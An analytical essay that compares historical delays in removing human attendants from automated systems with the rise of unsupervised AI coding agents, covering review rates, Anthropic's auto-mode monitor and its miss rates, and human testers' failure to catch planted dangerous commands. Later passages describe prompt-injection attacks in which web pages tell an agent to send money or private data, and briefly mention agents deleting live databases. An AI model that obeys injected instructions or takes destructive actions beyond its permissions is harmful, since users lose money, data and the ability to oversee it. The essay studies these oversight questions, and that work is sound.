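Yet few doctors' offices used it at first. FDA approval had not brought rapid adoption of Sedasys, the sedation machine, either. Researchers who searched a large database of American insurance claims found about 15,000 for autonomous eye tests of all brands between January 2021 and June 2023, or roughly 6,000 a year. The database does not include every claim, but even if the true number were ten times higher, fewer than one in 600 of the roughly 38 million people with diabetes in the United States would have had the test in a given year. An office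 has to buy a special camera and train someone to use it, and a small practice may have too few patients with diabetes to recover the cost.

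## What delayed each system and what ended the delay

New York let owners run automatic elevators without an operator at least twelve years before anyone sold one that could handle a busy office tower. The FDA authorized the eye test for diabetes in 2018, but few doctors' offices used it over the next five years. The table dates capability, permission and use separately because they can come in almost any order. In the rail crew and Sedasys cases, somebody always stayed on watch, so the dates refer to doing the work with the smaller or less specialized team.

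| Job | First demonstration | Capability date | Permission date | Adoption date | Main brake | What ended the delay, or why it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators in New York office towers | 1898, in houses | About 1950 | 1938 or earlier | About 1960 | No machine for heavy traffic, then the cost of converting old buildings | Better controls and doors, then new construction |
| Airliner landings | 1945 | None yet | Late 1960s in fog, with a crew; none without | None | The crew must supervise and take over | Continues: the pilots are aboard anyway |
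| Metro trains | 1960 | By 1981, on new lines | 1981 | None worldwide (14 percent of lines in 2023) | Cost of rebuilding old lines | New lines, and replacement of worn-out equipment |
| Main-line passenger trains | By 2018, with a driver aboard | None yet | None | None | Detecting obstacles and handling breakdowns | Continues |
| Ore trains in Western Australia | 2014 | About 2017 | 2018 | 2018 | Unfinished engineering | The engineers finished |
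| American diesels without firemen | By 1937 | Disputed; by 1963 on most freight trains | 1963 award, which lapsed in 1966; 1972 settlement | Gradual | Union agreement and state laws | Attrition |
| British trains with the driver closing the doors | By 1983 | By 1983, with suitable trains and stations | 1983 | None nationally (about a third of trains in 2017) | Union agreements | Continues on many routes |
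| Futures trading in Chicago | About 1970, for shares | About 1990 | 1999, for CME's main contract by day | 2004 | Traders stayed where others traded, and members owned the exchanges | Competition from electronic exchanges |
| Sedation for colonoscopy (Sedasys) | By 2007 | 2007 at the earliest | 2013 in the United States | None | Safety doubts, then payment rules | The maker withdrew it in 2016 |
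| Clearing low-risk screening mammograms | About 2000, as an aid to radiologists | About 2023 | 2026 in the EU, subject to national guidelines | None | Collecting evidence, then national rules | Continues |

### How much of the delay is left

Most of these delays are much shorter when counted from the capability date. Office towers adopted automatic elevators about 62 years after Otis began selling them for houses, but only about 10 years after Otis had one that could handle office traffic. The delay in trading falls from 34 years to 14, and the delay before European certification for mammograms falls from 26 years to about 3. Rio Tinto's ore trains took about four years to go from first tests to full use, but only a little over a year from the first run without a driver.

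These figures depend on judgments about when a machine was good enough. If engineers could have combined collective control with power doors by 1938, the elevator delay would be 22 years instead of 10, still only about a third of 62 years. We know that Kobe's metro trains could run alone in 1981 because the city let them, so the dates for capability and permission are necessarily the same. Paris line 14 gives better evidence of the metro delay because its equipment was working about a year before the line opened.

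The delay in the British dispute over guards is hardly any shorter when counted from the point at which the technology was capable. Drivers could close the doors themselves by 1983, but 34 years later they had sole control of only about a third of trains. Only the metro's delay is longer by this measure, and labor agreements were the main cause of the British one. Labor agreements therefore matter more than the other cases suggest, at least where a union can stop the service.

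### What ended the delays

New construction helped in more of these industries than anything else. Otis's new elevators first went into new office buildings, and nearly all the unattended metro lines were newly built. CME similarly began daytime electronic trading with a new contract that had no trading pit. A new site has no old equipment to remove and no workers to dismiss, and an automatic system may cost only slightly more than a non-automatic one.

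Some operators, mainly railways, also made deals with their workers. American railroads eliminated firemen's jobs as people left, and paid the remaining crew members extra when they cut brakemen. Paris offered its metro drivers other jobs or promotion. Southern's drivers settled for a raise and a promise about staffing. By contrast, the Empire State Building's managers planned to dismiss most of their elevator operators.

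Outside competition was decisive only in trading. Customers could send their orders to Frankfurt instead of the London pit, but commuters can't choose another company's metro for the same route.

Strikes and labor shortages give employers a reason to automate, but they don't provide a working machine or permission to use it, so they have done less to end delays than their reputation suggests. The 1945 elevator strike probably made building owners more eager to buy automatic elevators, but the machine they needed was still five years away. American hospitals have been short of radiologists for years and still have a physician read every image.

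Almost every case involved added safety features, which usually did more than reassure people. Elevator doors that reversed before touching a passenger replaced part of the operator's job, and platform doors replaced part of the train driver's, so adding them is better understood as completing the automation. The clearest example of a feature meant only to reassure is the recorded elevator voice that told passengers to be calm.

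Rule changes seldom ended a delay by themselves. The Australian regulator approved driverless ore trains about seven months after their first run, but Rio Tinto was responsible for the years of delay before that. Sedasys found very few buyers after the FDA approved it. The rule change with the largest effect may have been the European directive that let Frankfurt's exchange put terminals in London, but it concerned access to foreign markets, not whether a computer could be trusted to match trades.

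### Closed surroundings

Machines have mostly worked alone first where their owners could prevent unexpected events. An elevator runs in a shaft behind locked doors, and an unattended metro train usually runs behind platform doors. An electronic exchange accepts only orders in a fixed format, and software that screens mammograms performs only one task. Rio Tinto's trains run in the open, but they cross country with few people on track the company controls, while main-line passenger trains have none of these advantages.

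Because a system's surroundings matter, it is harder to separate missing capability from cost. London's trains could run without staff if the city widened the tunnels and rebuilt the stations, or if somebody built a train that could cope with the tunnels as they are. The obstacle is cost if we consider the first solution and capability if we consider the second. A railway faces the same choice when it decides whether to pay for fences or wait for better sensors.

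### Permission without buyers

Sedasys shows that permission may do little to get a system adopted. *Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, attributes the machine's failure to a lack of market demand, which it traces to opposition from anesthesiologists, the narrow range of procedures and the machine's inability to raise a dose by itself. It concludes that companies should not develop products that need expert groups' approval without those groups' input or support.

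That advice only partly fits the history. The anesthesiologists' society had dropped its outright opposition to the machine before the FDA approved it. Expert support can help a product get approved, but even the society's full support would not have changed the payment rules, which gave clinics little reason to buy the machine.

### Telephone exchanges as a check

American telephone exchanges were slow to automate even compared with the systems in the table, which makes them a useful check on these comparisons. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. A few companies outside the AT&T system bought it first, especially for small rural exchanges that had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock. Like the early house elevator, the switch was useful in small settings long before it could handle large ones.

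AT&T tested automatic switching equipment in the early 1900s and found no real savings and no improvement in service. Its operators were already fast and accurate. Feigenbaum and Gross report that the machines did not match the operators' speed and accuracy until around 1917, when the company began advising its regional subsidiaries to install automatic switching in large cities. AT&T expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

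Automatic switching could therefore handle a big-city exchange by about 1917. Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, so it became the norm in the 1930s. Adoption thus took roughly 20 years from the time the technology was ready, compared with nearly 90 years from Strowger's invention to the end of the last manual exchange.

To find out what conversion involved, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city switched to dial service. AT&T had no complete list, so they searched company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and identified 688 cities that had dial service by April 1940. They combined these dates with census records of individual workers from 1910 to 1940. In cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually converted all at once, they compared employment before and after the change with employment in cities that had not converted.

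The number of telephone operators fell by nearly half, but companies still needed them for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. The companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and fewer electricians. Total employment in the industry fell by about 30 percent, while the number of managers rose slightly. These changes suggest that the companies reorganized their work around the automatic switch as well as replacing operators with it.

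AT&T's records describe many of the other changes. Callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. They couldn't dial a name using only numbers, so the company added letters to the dial and callers dialed the first part of the name. Operators had also timed calls and written the billing tickets, and the company had to reassign or automate that work. Each city needed new telephones and directories, some exchanges needed new buildings, and customers had to be taught to dial.

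Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a company might delay automation. In the model, several activities, such as billing and maintenance, depend on the shared task of connecting calls. Automating either an activity or the shared task saves money, but having one automatic and the other manual adds expense.

Suppose an activity costs 85 cents per call when done by hand. Automating either of its two tasks saves 10 cents, but automating only one creates a mismatch that adds 15. Automating only the switching therefore raises the cost to 90 cents, while automating both tasks lowers it to 65. To get that saving across the business, though, the company has to pay to automate every activity, which makes sense only if the market is large or the equipment is cheap and good enough.

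City size had a large effect on which cities got dial service first. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Cities where more young women had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labor market, were no more likely to convert early, even though AT&T had complained of a shortage of operators.

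Protecting jobs doesn't convincingly explain the delay either. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes telephone operating as a high-turnover job, often a young woman's first, so AT&T could have reduced its workforce fairly quickly through attrition. The job cuts did attract hostile newspaper coverage and congressional hearings, but these came with the conversions and can't explain the decades of delay before them.

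Cost explains the order in which cities converted much better than distrust does, since there is no obvious reason why people in small towns would have trusted a switch less. Managers in the regional companies did doubt that the switches would be reliable or save money, and some customers resented having to dial their own calls.

American regulation is also an unlikely cause, because state-run telephone services abroad were slow too. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's change lasted from 1912 to 1991. These comparisons don't rule out monopoly as a cause, since AT&T had little competition in most of its markets and the foreign services belonged to the state.

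We can't tell from the study how much of the delay in the first thirty years came from improving the switches and how much from working out how to reorganize around them, because AT&T was doing both at once. The census figures show what changed when a city converted, but not how long the prospect of those changes had delayed the company. Cost is a firmer explanation for the decades after 1919, when AT&T had a working system and a method for installing it but small towns still went without.

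### How long technologies usually take to spread

Factories were slow to adopt electric motors for similar reasons, though the last part of the change was quick. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of the power for driving machinery at just over 50 percent in 1919. Devine (1983) found that motors provided about 78 percent in 1929, some 45 years after their first use in a factory.

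Many factory owners put off electrification because their old plants still worked. In these plants, steam or water power turned long shafts that drove the machines through belts. When owners did add an electric motor, they often used it to turn a section of shaft and left everything else in place. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. The machines could then be arranged in the order of the work in a light, single-story building, but this usually meant building a new factory.

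New construction again helped end the delay, but labor costs mattered more in factories than they seem to have in telephone exchanges. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Electricity had also become cheaper. David and Wright credit the combination of these factors, so it is hard to say how quickly factories would have changed with only one of them.

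Economists have also measured delays across many technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gave an average of 47 years but a median of 35, because a few very long delays pulled the average up.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each technology arrived in a country from how its use grew there. Growth is usually fast at first and then slows, so a country where use is still rising steeply probably started later than one where it is leveling off. For American steamships and motor ships, this method gives 1813, 25 years after the country's first steamboat patent. In the 2008 version, they discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise, including some that put a technology's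 arrival more than ten years before its invention.

The 45-year average is a poor benchmark for the delays in the table. It is measured from invention, so it includes years when the machine didn't yet work well. It also ends when a country begins to use the technology, whether or not someone is watching it, so an elevator with an operator would count as adopted.

These delays seem to have become shorter. In the 2008 study, the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption was about 4.3 years shorter for every decade later it was invented. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years. The delay was 39 years for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

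Part of the recent improvement may be an illusion. 4G entered service in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so the study could not have recorded an adoption time longer than 14 years. The results also depend on the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives an average adoption time of 37 years, although people were driving electric cars before the First World War. Solar power took 56 years. Still, adoption was already getting faster among technologies invented before 1950, so digital networks can't account for the whole trend.

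Faster arrival has not always meant heavier use. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that differences between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) separated arrival from later use and found that poor countries had been catching up on arrival and falling further behind on use. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do, though mobile networks are an exception.

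None of this research measured how long people kept watching machines that could work alone. That period may have shortened along with the others, or it may have stayed the same while companies bought new machines sooner.

### Automations that people trusted quickly

The table also overstates how long people keep watching automated systems, because writers notice long delays. If 80 of 100 automated jobs lose their attendant after one year and the other 20 after twenty years, the average delay is 4.8 years, but someone who studies only the slow cases will conclude that it is 20. Studying only slow cases also makes it hard to identify causes, since unions, strict regulators or nervous customers may have been just as common where the delay was short.

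Card-fraud detection is one of the quick cases, going from a new product to common use in about seven years even though the software's reasoning was hard to explain. According to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, the Falcon system appeared in 1992 and used a neural network to estimate the likelihood of fraud during a purchase. By May 1999, according to *EFalcon Preys on Credit Fraud* (1999), it covered more than 260 million cards, and most card processors consulted it before authorizing a charge.

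Human analysts still decided what to do about suspicious transactions, and Falcon gave reasons for its scores partly to help them. It is unclear when banks first let a score block a purchase without an analyst, but they can't have had a person approve every purchase, because each check takes 40 to 60 milliseconds according to FICO's *Infographic*. FICO has an interest in praising Falcon because it sells it, but the system's speed is hardly in doubt.

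Banks could add a fraud score to a payment system without rebuilding the rest of it. Feigenbaum and Gross cite fraud detection as an example of AI that fits into existing work, unlike automatic telephone switching. The bank that paid for the software also kept much of the saving from reduced fraud. If the software blocked an honest customer, the bank could apologize and approve the next attempt, whereas a railway cannot undo the harm when a train hits someone.

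Some machines in the earlier cases also got permission quickly. The FAA certified Garmin's emergency landing system for small aircraft within about a year of its introduction, and ChestLink got permission to clear normal chest X-rays in Europe in about the same year that it became good enough. Errors in these jobs can be fatal, so early permission doesn't require that mistakes be minor. It helped that the alternative to Garmin's system was usually a crash, and that ChestLink handled only the clearest cases.

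Products that can cause harm can also spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the middle of the twentieth century because doctors could use them without changing much else about how they worked. Farmers quickly adopted hybrid corn where it suited local conditions, since they could plant it in the same fields with much the same methods. Neither example involves removing an attendant, but both support the idea that the amount of reorganization a technology requires affects how fast it spreads.

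The eye test for diabetes is a counterexample because it received permission early and still spread slowly. A small practice that bought the camera might have only a few dozen patients to test, whereas banks could divide the cost of fraud software among millions of cards.

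## Would software agents face similar delays?

Like card-fraud software, an AI agent runs on computers its users already own, and by late 2026 agents can work alone for hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May, more than 70 percent of the people using its agent, Codex, gave it a task that would have taken a person over an hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leaves agents running experiments overnight and finds finished code ready for review in the morning.

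An agent can be unattended in the sense that nobody approves its individual steps, or in the sense that nobody reviews its result before it takes effect. Nuro's agents work through the night without anyone approving each step, but engineers still review the code, much as a radiologist checks an AI-drafted report. A user who lets an agent act without approval, but watches and can interrupt it, is still supervising it. So far, people have stopped approving steps much faster than they have stopped reviewing results.

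### The case for long delays

The best-known case for long delays is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI's main economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. In their view, a better model changes little until someone builds a useful product with it and organizations rearrange their work around that product.

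Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns failures that tests don't reveal. The medical-records company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what physicians already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also surveyed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as by predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

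An average success rate can hide this kind of unreliability. Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of their jobs. One always fails at the same kind of job, so its owner can give that work to somebody else. The other fails at random, so a person has to check everything it does. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, which suggests that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

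Developers can't always fix the problem by letting agents practice. A program can play millions of chess games against itself in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers had to keep each round of road testing safe. Much of what employees know is unwritten and varies by company, so agents may have to learn it separately at each one. Regulators add further delay where mistakes are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should.

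In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the argument to programming, which has few regulatory barriers. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Agents have taken over much of the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the other two parts even if the technical barriers disappear, because society can use law and custom to hold people accountable.

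This is a good reason to expect firms to keep employing engineers, but a weaker one to expect engineers to check every change. The owner of an office tower is responsible for its elevators without having to ride in them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve everything an agent does. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that such approval usually becomes a formality or loses out to a cheaper and less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited access and actions that people can reverse. The disagreement is therefore over how soon people will stop reviewing important results.

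### When people can't review fast enough

Human work after coding seems to limit how much software companies release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Using all the available tools raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

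Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to extra code being a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that more code is useless without a matching increase in human work.

A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how strict this limit is. Output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code, H is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Eight times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more unless people also did more work or machines took over the human work.

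The 30 percent figure is weak evidence about unattended agents, however. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate the effect of the most autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. Removing human review would not solve every problem either. New apps have multiplied in the main app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased.

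Human reviewers can fall behind when AI speeds up coding. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief decided in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached that goal, and AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review on average.

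The company responded mainly by reviewing less of the code by hand:

| Share of proposed code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. The total number of changes also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

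He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse. This is encouraging, but this measure misses faults that stay hidden for months and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its engineers' spending on it, so its experience is better evidence of how quickly a willing firm can cut human review than of what a typical firm has done.

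Public AI projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy users probably caused it. For the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their work was already reviewed less than other contributors' work before such agents were in use.

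Automated review may not relieve the remaining human reviewers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used automated review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The software company StrongDM has avoided the problem by forbidding human review of its agents' code. Few firms have gone that far, but StrongDM could do it without anyone changing a law or negotiating with a union.

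### The case for short delays

Software agents avoid much of what slowed the earlier machines. A metro operator has to rebuild its stations before it can run trains without drivers, but a programmer can try an agent on a copy of the code and delete the result if it is bad. A single user can often let an agent work alone by changing a setting. A firm that waits too long may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, as happened to the London futures exchange. Models also improve quickly. Three leading ones came out between September 2025 and February 2026, while He and colleagues were collecting their data.

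AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study the essay cites, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals. In another, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

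These figures show that professionals can adopt AI without their institutions' help, but they don't show that anyone lets it work unsupervised. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. AI Futures Project's better example is the AI laboratories, which have few regulators to satisfy, know the technology well, and can use each new model in their own research as soon as they have it.

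Other replies question whether past technologies are a good guide. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the assumption that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely adopted the last one. It mentions that an AI with enough general skill might move into new kinds of work without much practice there. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't prove that later ones will be gradual. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how long a hospital or a bank will require a person to check the AI's work.

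Frequent model releases can also prolong supervision, because evidence about an old model applies only partly to its replacement. By the 3/n rule, it takes 30,000 jobs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A popular agent can do 30,000 jobs far sooner than an airliner can make 30,000 landings. But someone has to check whether those jobs succeeded, which is easier for a program that runs or crashes than for legal advice.

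### How much independence people give agents

The best measurements come from the companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

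Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) This suggests that many had switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. They may also have been giving the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic attributed part of it to growing trust and more ambitious use. These long turns then got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. A change in who uses the product can therefore look like a change in how much people trust it.

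Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. These figures have serious limits. An AI model classified the actions and tended to label them as involving a person when none was involved, but the researchers also could not see whether somebody reviewed the work later. They could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about medicine or law.

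By the summer of 2026, agents were increasingly acting without a user's approval of each action. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. On August 14, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

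Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. To test whether they were, Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. Bainbridge made a similar observation about people who watch automated plants.

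The results also show that a tired reviewer adds little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. Together, the two checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Owners of valuable code might have been more careful.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. That rate would be alarming if agents often attempted dangerous actions. If only one in every 10,000 of an agent's actions were dangerous, about one in every 91,000 would be a dangerous action that auto mode missed.

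People do pay attention when a question seems worth answering. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Checking a plan or a finished result may therefore remain useful long after people stop approving each step. They also stop because nobody can approve every command when sessions last for hours or several run at once, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic.

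### Which obstacles carry over

Distrust is a weak obstacle to letting programming agents work alone. Many users turned off permission checks before Anthropic had a safer replacement, so they may have trusted the agent too much. People also give permission more readily because they are often the ones whose work gets easier. Elevator operators had little to gain from automation and did not get to decide whether it happened.

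Labor agreements should matter less than they did on the railways, since few programmers work under union contracts that set how many people a job requires. In licensed professions, the law may already allow only people with a license to do tasks such as signing prescriptions, so doctors don't need to strike to keep machines from doing them.

Software agents also face delays while work is reorganized around them, though on a smaller scale. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in projects created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Newer projects also use more modern programming tools, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern resembles that of elevators and metros, which were easier to automate in new buildings and on new lines. The company took ten months to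 rebuild its review process around AI, whereas AT&T took decades to replace its telephone exchanges.

Rules and liability will probably cause the longest delays in regulated work. Delays from missing capability are harder to judge, because agents improve quickly and their abilities vary widely from task to task. The important factors for any particular job are how often the agent fails, whether anyone can detect the failure, and how much damage it does before they do. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will adopt agents as programming has, but notes that checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust.

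Past delays don't give us a number to apply to agents, partly because people remember slow cases better than quick ones. But they do suggest that the delay will depend on the job:

| Work | Who gives permission | Can errors be undone? | Who pays for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding inside a firm | A developer, manager or administrator | Usually, until the code is in use or data is lost | The firm |
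| Payments and purchases | The account holder, with the cooperation of banks and sellers | Often for purchases, seldom for bank transfers | The account holder, unless a bank, seller or agent provider agrees to |
| Licensed medical or legal decisions | Lawmakers, regulators, courts and professional bodies | Often not | The patient or client first, then possibly the professional, the institution or an insurer |

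### Coding inside a firm

A firm that lets an agent change its own code receives the savings and pays for most of the mistakes. The firm can run automatic tests, release a change to a few users first, and restore the old version if something breaks. Rio Tinto had the same advantage on its ore railway.

Some code deserves more caution because a bad change can delete customers' records or expose private information, and restoring the old code won't undo either. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of open-source developers in which code written with almost no supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to share their data, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that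 stories of agents deleting live databases spread because such carelessness is unusual, but they admit that good data on poorly supervised agents don't exist.

If models keep improving and failures don't become more common, firms where agents write nearly all the code will probably put most code changes into use without human review by the end of 2028. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes reviewed by humans fell by 21 percentage points in just over a year. At that rate, it would drop below half around the spring of 2027. Most firms will be slower because they are less enthusiastic and have more old code.

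This forecast would be wrong if people at most such firms still reviewed most changes at the end of 2028, even though unreviewed changes had caused no more trouble than reviewed ones. That result would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that accountability keeps people involved after the technical reasons for involving them are gone.

### Payments and purchases

Giving an agent permission to spend money can be as easy as giving it permission to write code, but the account holder doesn't control whether a mistaken payment can be reversed. A shop may refund a mistaken order, while a bank may be unable to recover a transfer. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but a charge may count as authorized if the cardholder told an agent to buy something and it bought the wrong thing.

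The value of having a person approve a payment depends heavily on its size. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one purchase out of 200. If the average purchase is $40 and refunds recover 80 percent of the money lost to mistakes, the expected loss is 4 cents per purchase. Having a person paid $30 an hour spend 30 seconds checking each one costs 25 cents. But if the agent makes mistakes just as often when sending suppliers $20,000 payments that can't be recovered, the expected loss is $100 per payment, so even ten minutes of checking, which costs $5, would be worthwhile.

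Criminals make this work harder than the example suggests. They can hide instructions in a web page that tell a visiting agent to send them money or private data, an attack called prompt injection. Elevators and trains had no comparable problem, because nobody could redirect them with written text. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. That is impressive, but repeated attempts at the same attack are not independent evidence. By the 3/n rule, 72 different attacks without a success are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 4 percent, and criminals will keep inventing new attacks.

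Some rules also require a person to approve payments. In the European Union, the payer must generally confirm an online payment with two forms of identification, with exceptions for small and recurring payments. An agent could therefore be allowed to buy groceries on its own long before it could buy a car.

If card companies or agent providers agree to cover mistaken purchases, many users will probably let agents make small, refundable purchases without approval within about two years. People will keep approving large transfers for longer, unless someone else agrees to cover those too. This forecast would be wrong if most users still insisted on approving every small purchase two years after providers agreed to cover the losses, which would mean distrust matters more here than it has in programming. It would also be wrong if businesses commonly let agents make large, irreversible payments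 without approval while bearing all the losses themselves, because liability would then be a weaker obstacle than it appears.

### Licensed medical and legal decisions

A doctor or lawyer can use an agent to prepare a decision, but usually can't give it the legal authority to make one. In American federal courts, for example, a lawyer must sign each document filed for a client and remains responsible for it. Several lawyers have been held responsible for citing cases that AI invented. A client who loses a case because of such an error may not get another chance, and a patient may not recover from a wrong treatment.

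Checking an agent's work in medicine or law takes expertise and time. A programmer can often test whether a fix works within minutes, but a physician may not know for months whether a diagnosis was right, and a lawyer may never know whether a different argument would have won. Agents will therefore collect evidence of their reliability more slowly in medicine and law than in programming, even if they are just as capable.

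Software agents may still get permission early for narrow tasks, as the eye test for diabetes and the software that clears normal chest X-rays did. An agent that renews routine prescriptions or completes a standard legal form might too. But the failure of Sedasys and the slow start of the eye test suggest that few offices will use a permitted agent if insurers won't pay for its work or it saves the office no money.

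People can also bypass the licensed professions. AI Futures Project points to patients who tell one another to skip the doctor and ask ChatGPT. The patient then makes the decision, much as elevator passengers began pressing the buttons themselves, and no regulator has to approve it. This could shift many minor medical and legal questions to AI without changing who may prescribe drugs or represent someone in court.

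Even if agents match or outperform professionals in trials by the end of 2027, licensed people will probably still sign most diagnoses, prescriptions and court filings at the end of 2030. This forecast would be wrong if, before then, a large American state or EU country let agents handle a broad category of these without a professional's approval and this became the usual practice there.

However, professionals may keep signing AI-drafted work after they have stopped really supervising it. If a physician signs hundreds of AI-drafted decisions a day and almost never changes one, the AI is working nearly unattended, even though the work is legally supervised. Hospitals and law firms could test how well professionals check drafts by planting errors in a few before anyone acts on them and counting how many are caught. The company that ran Anthropic's experiment did something similar when it slipped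 in dangerous commands.
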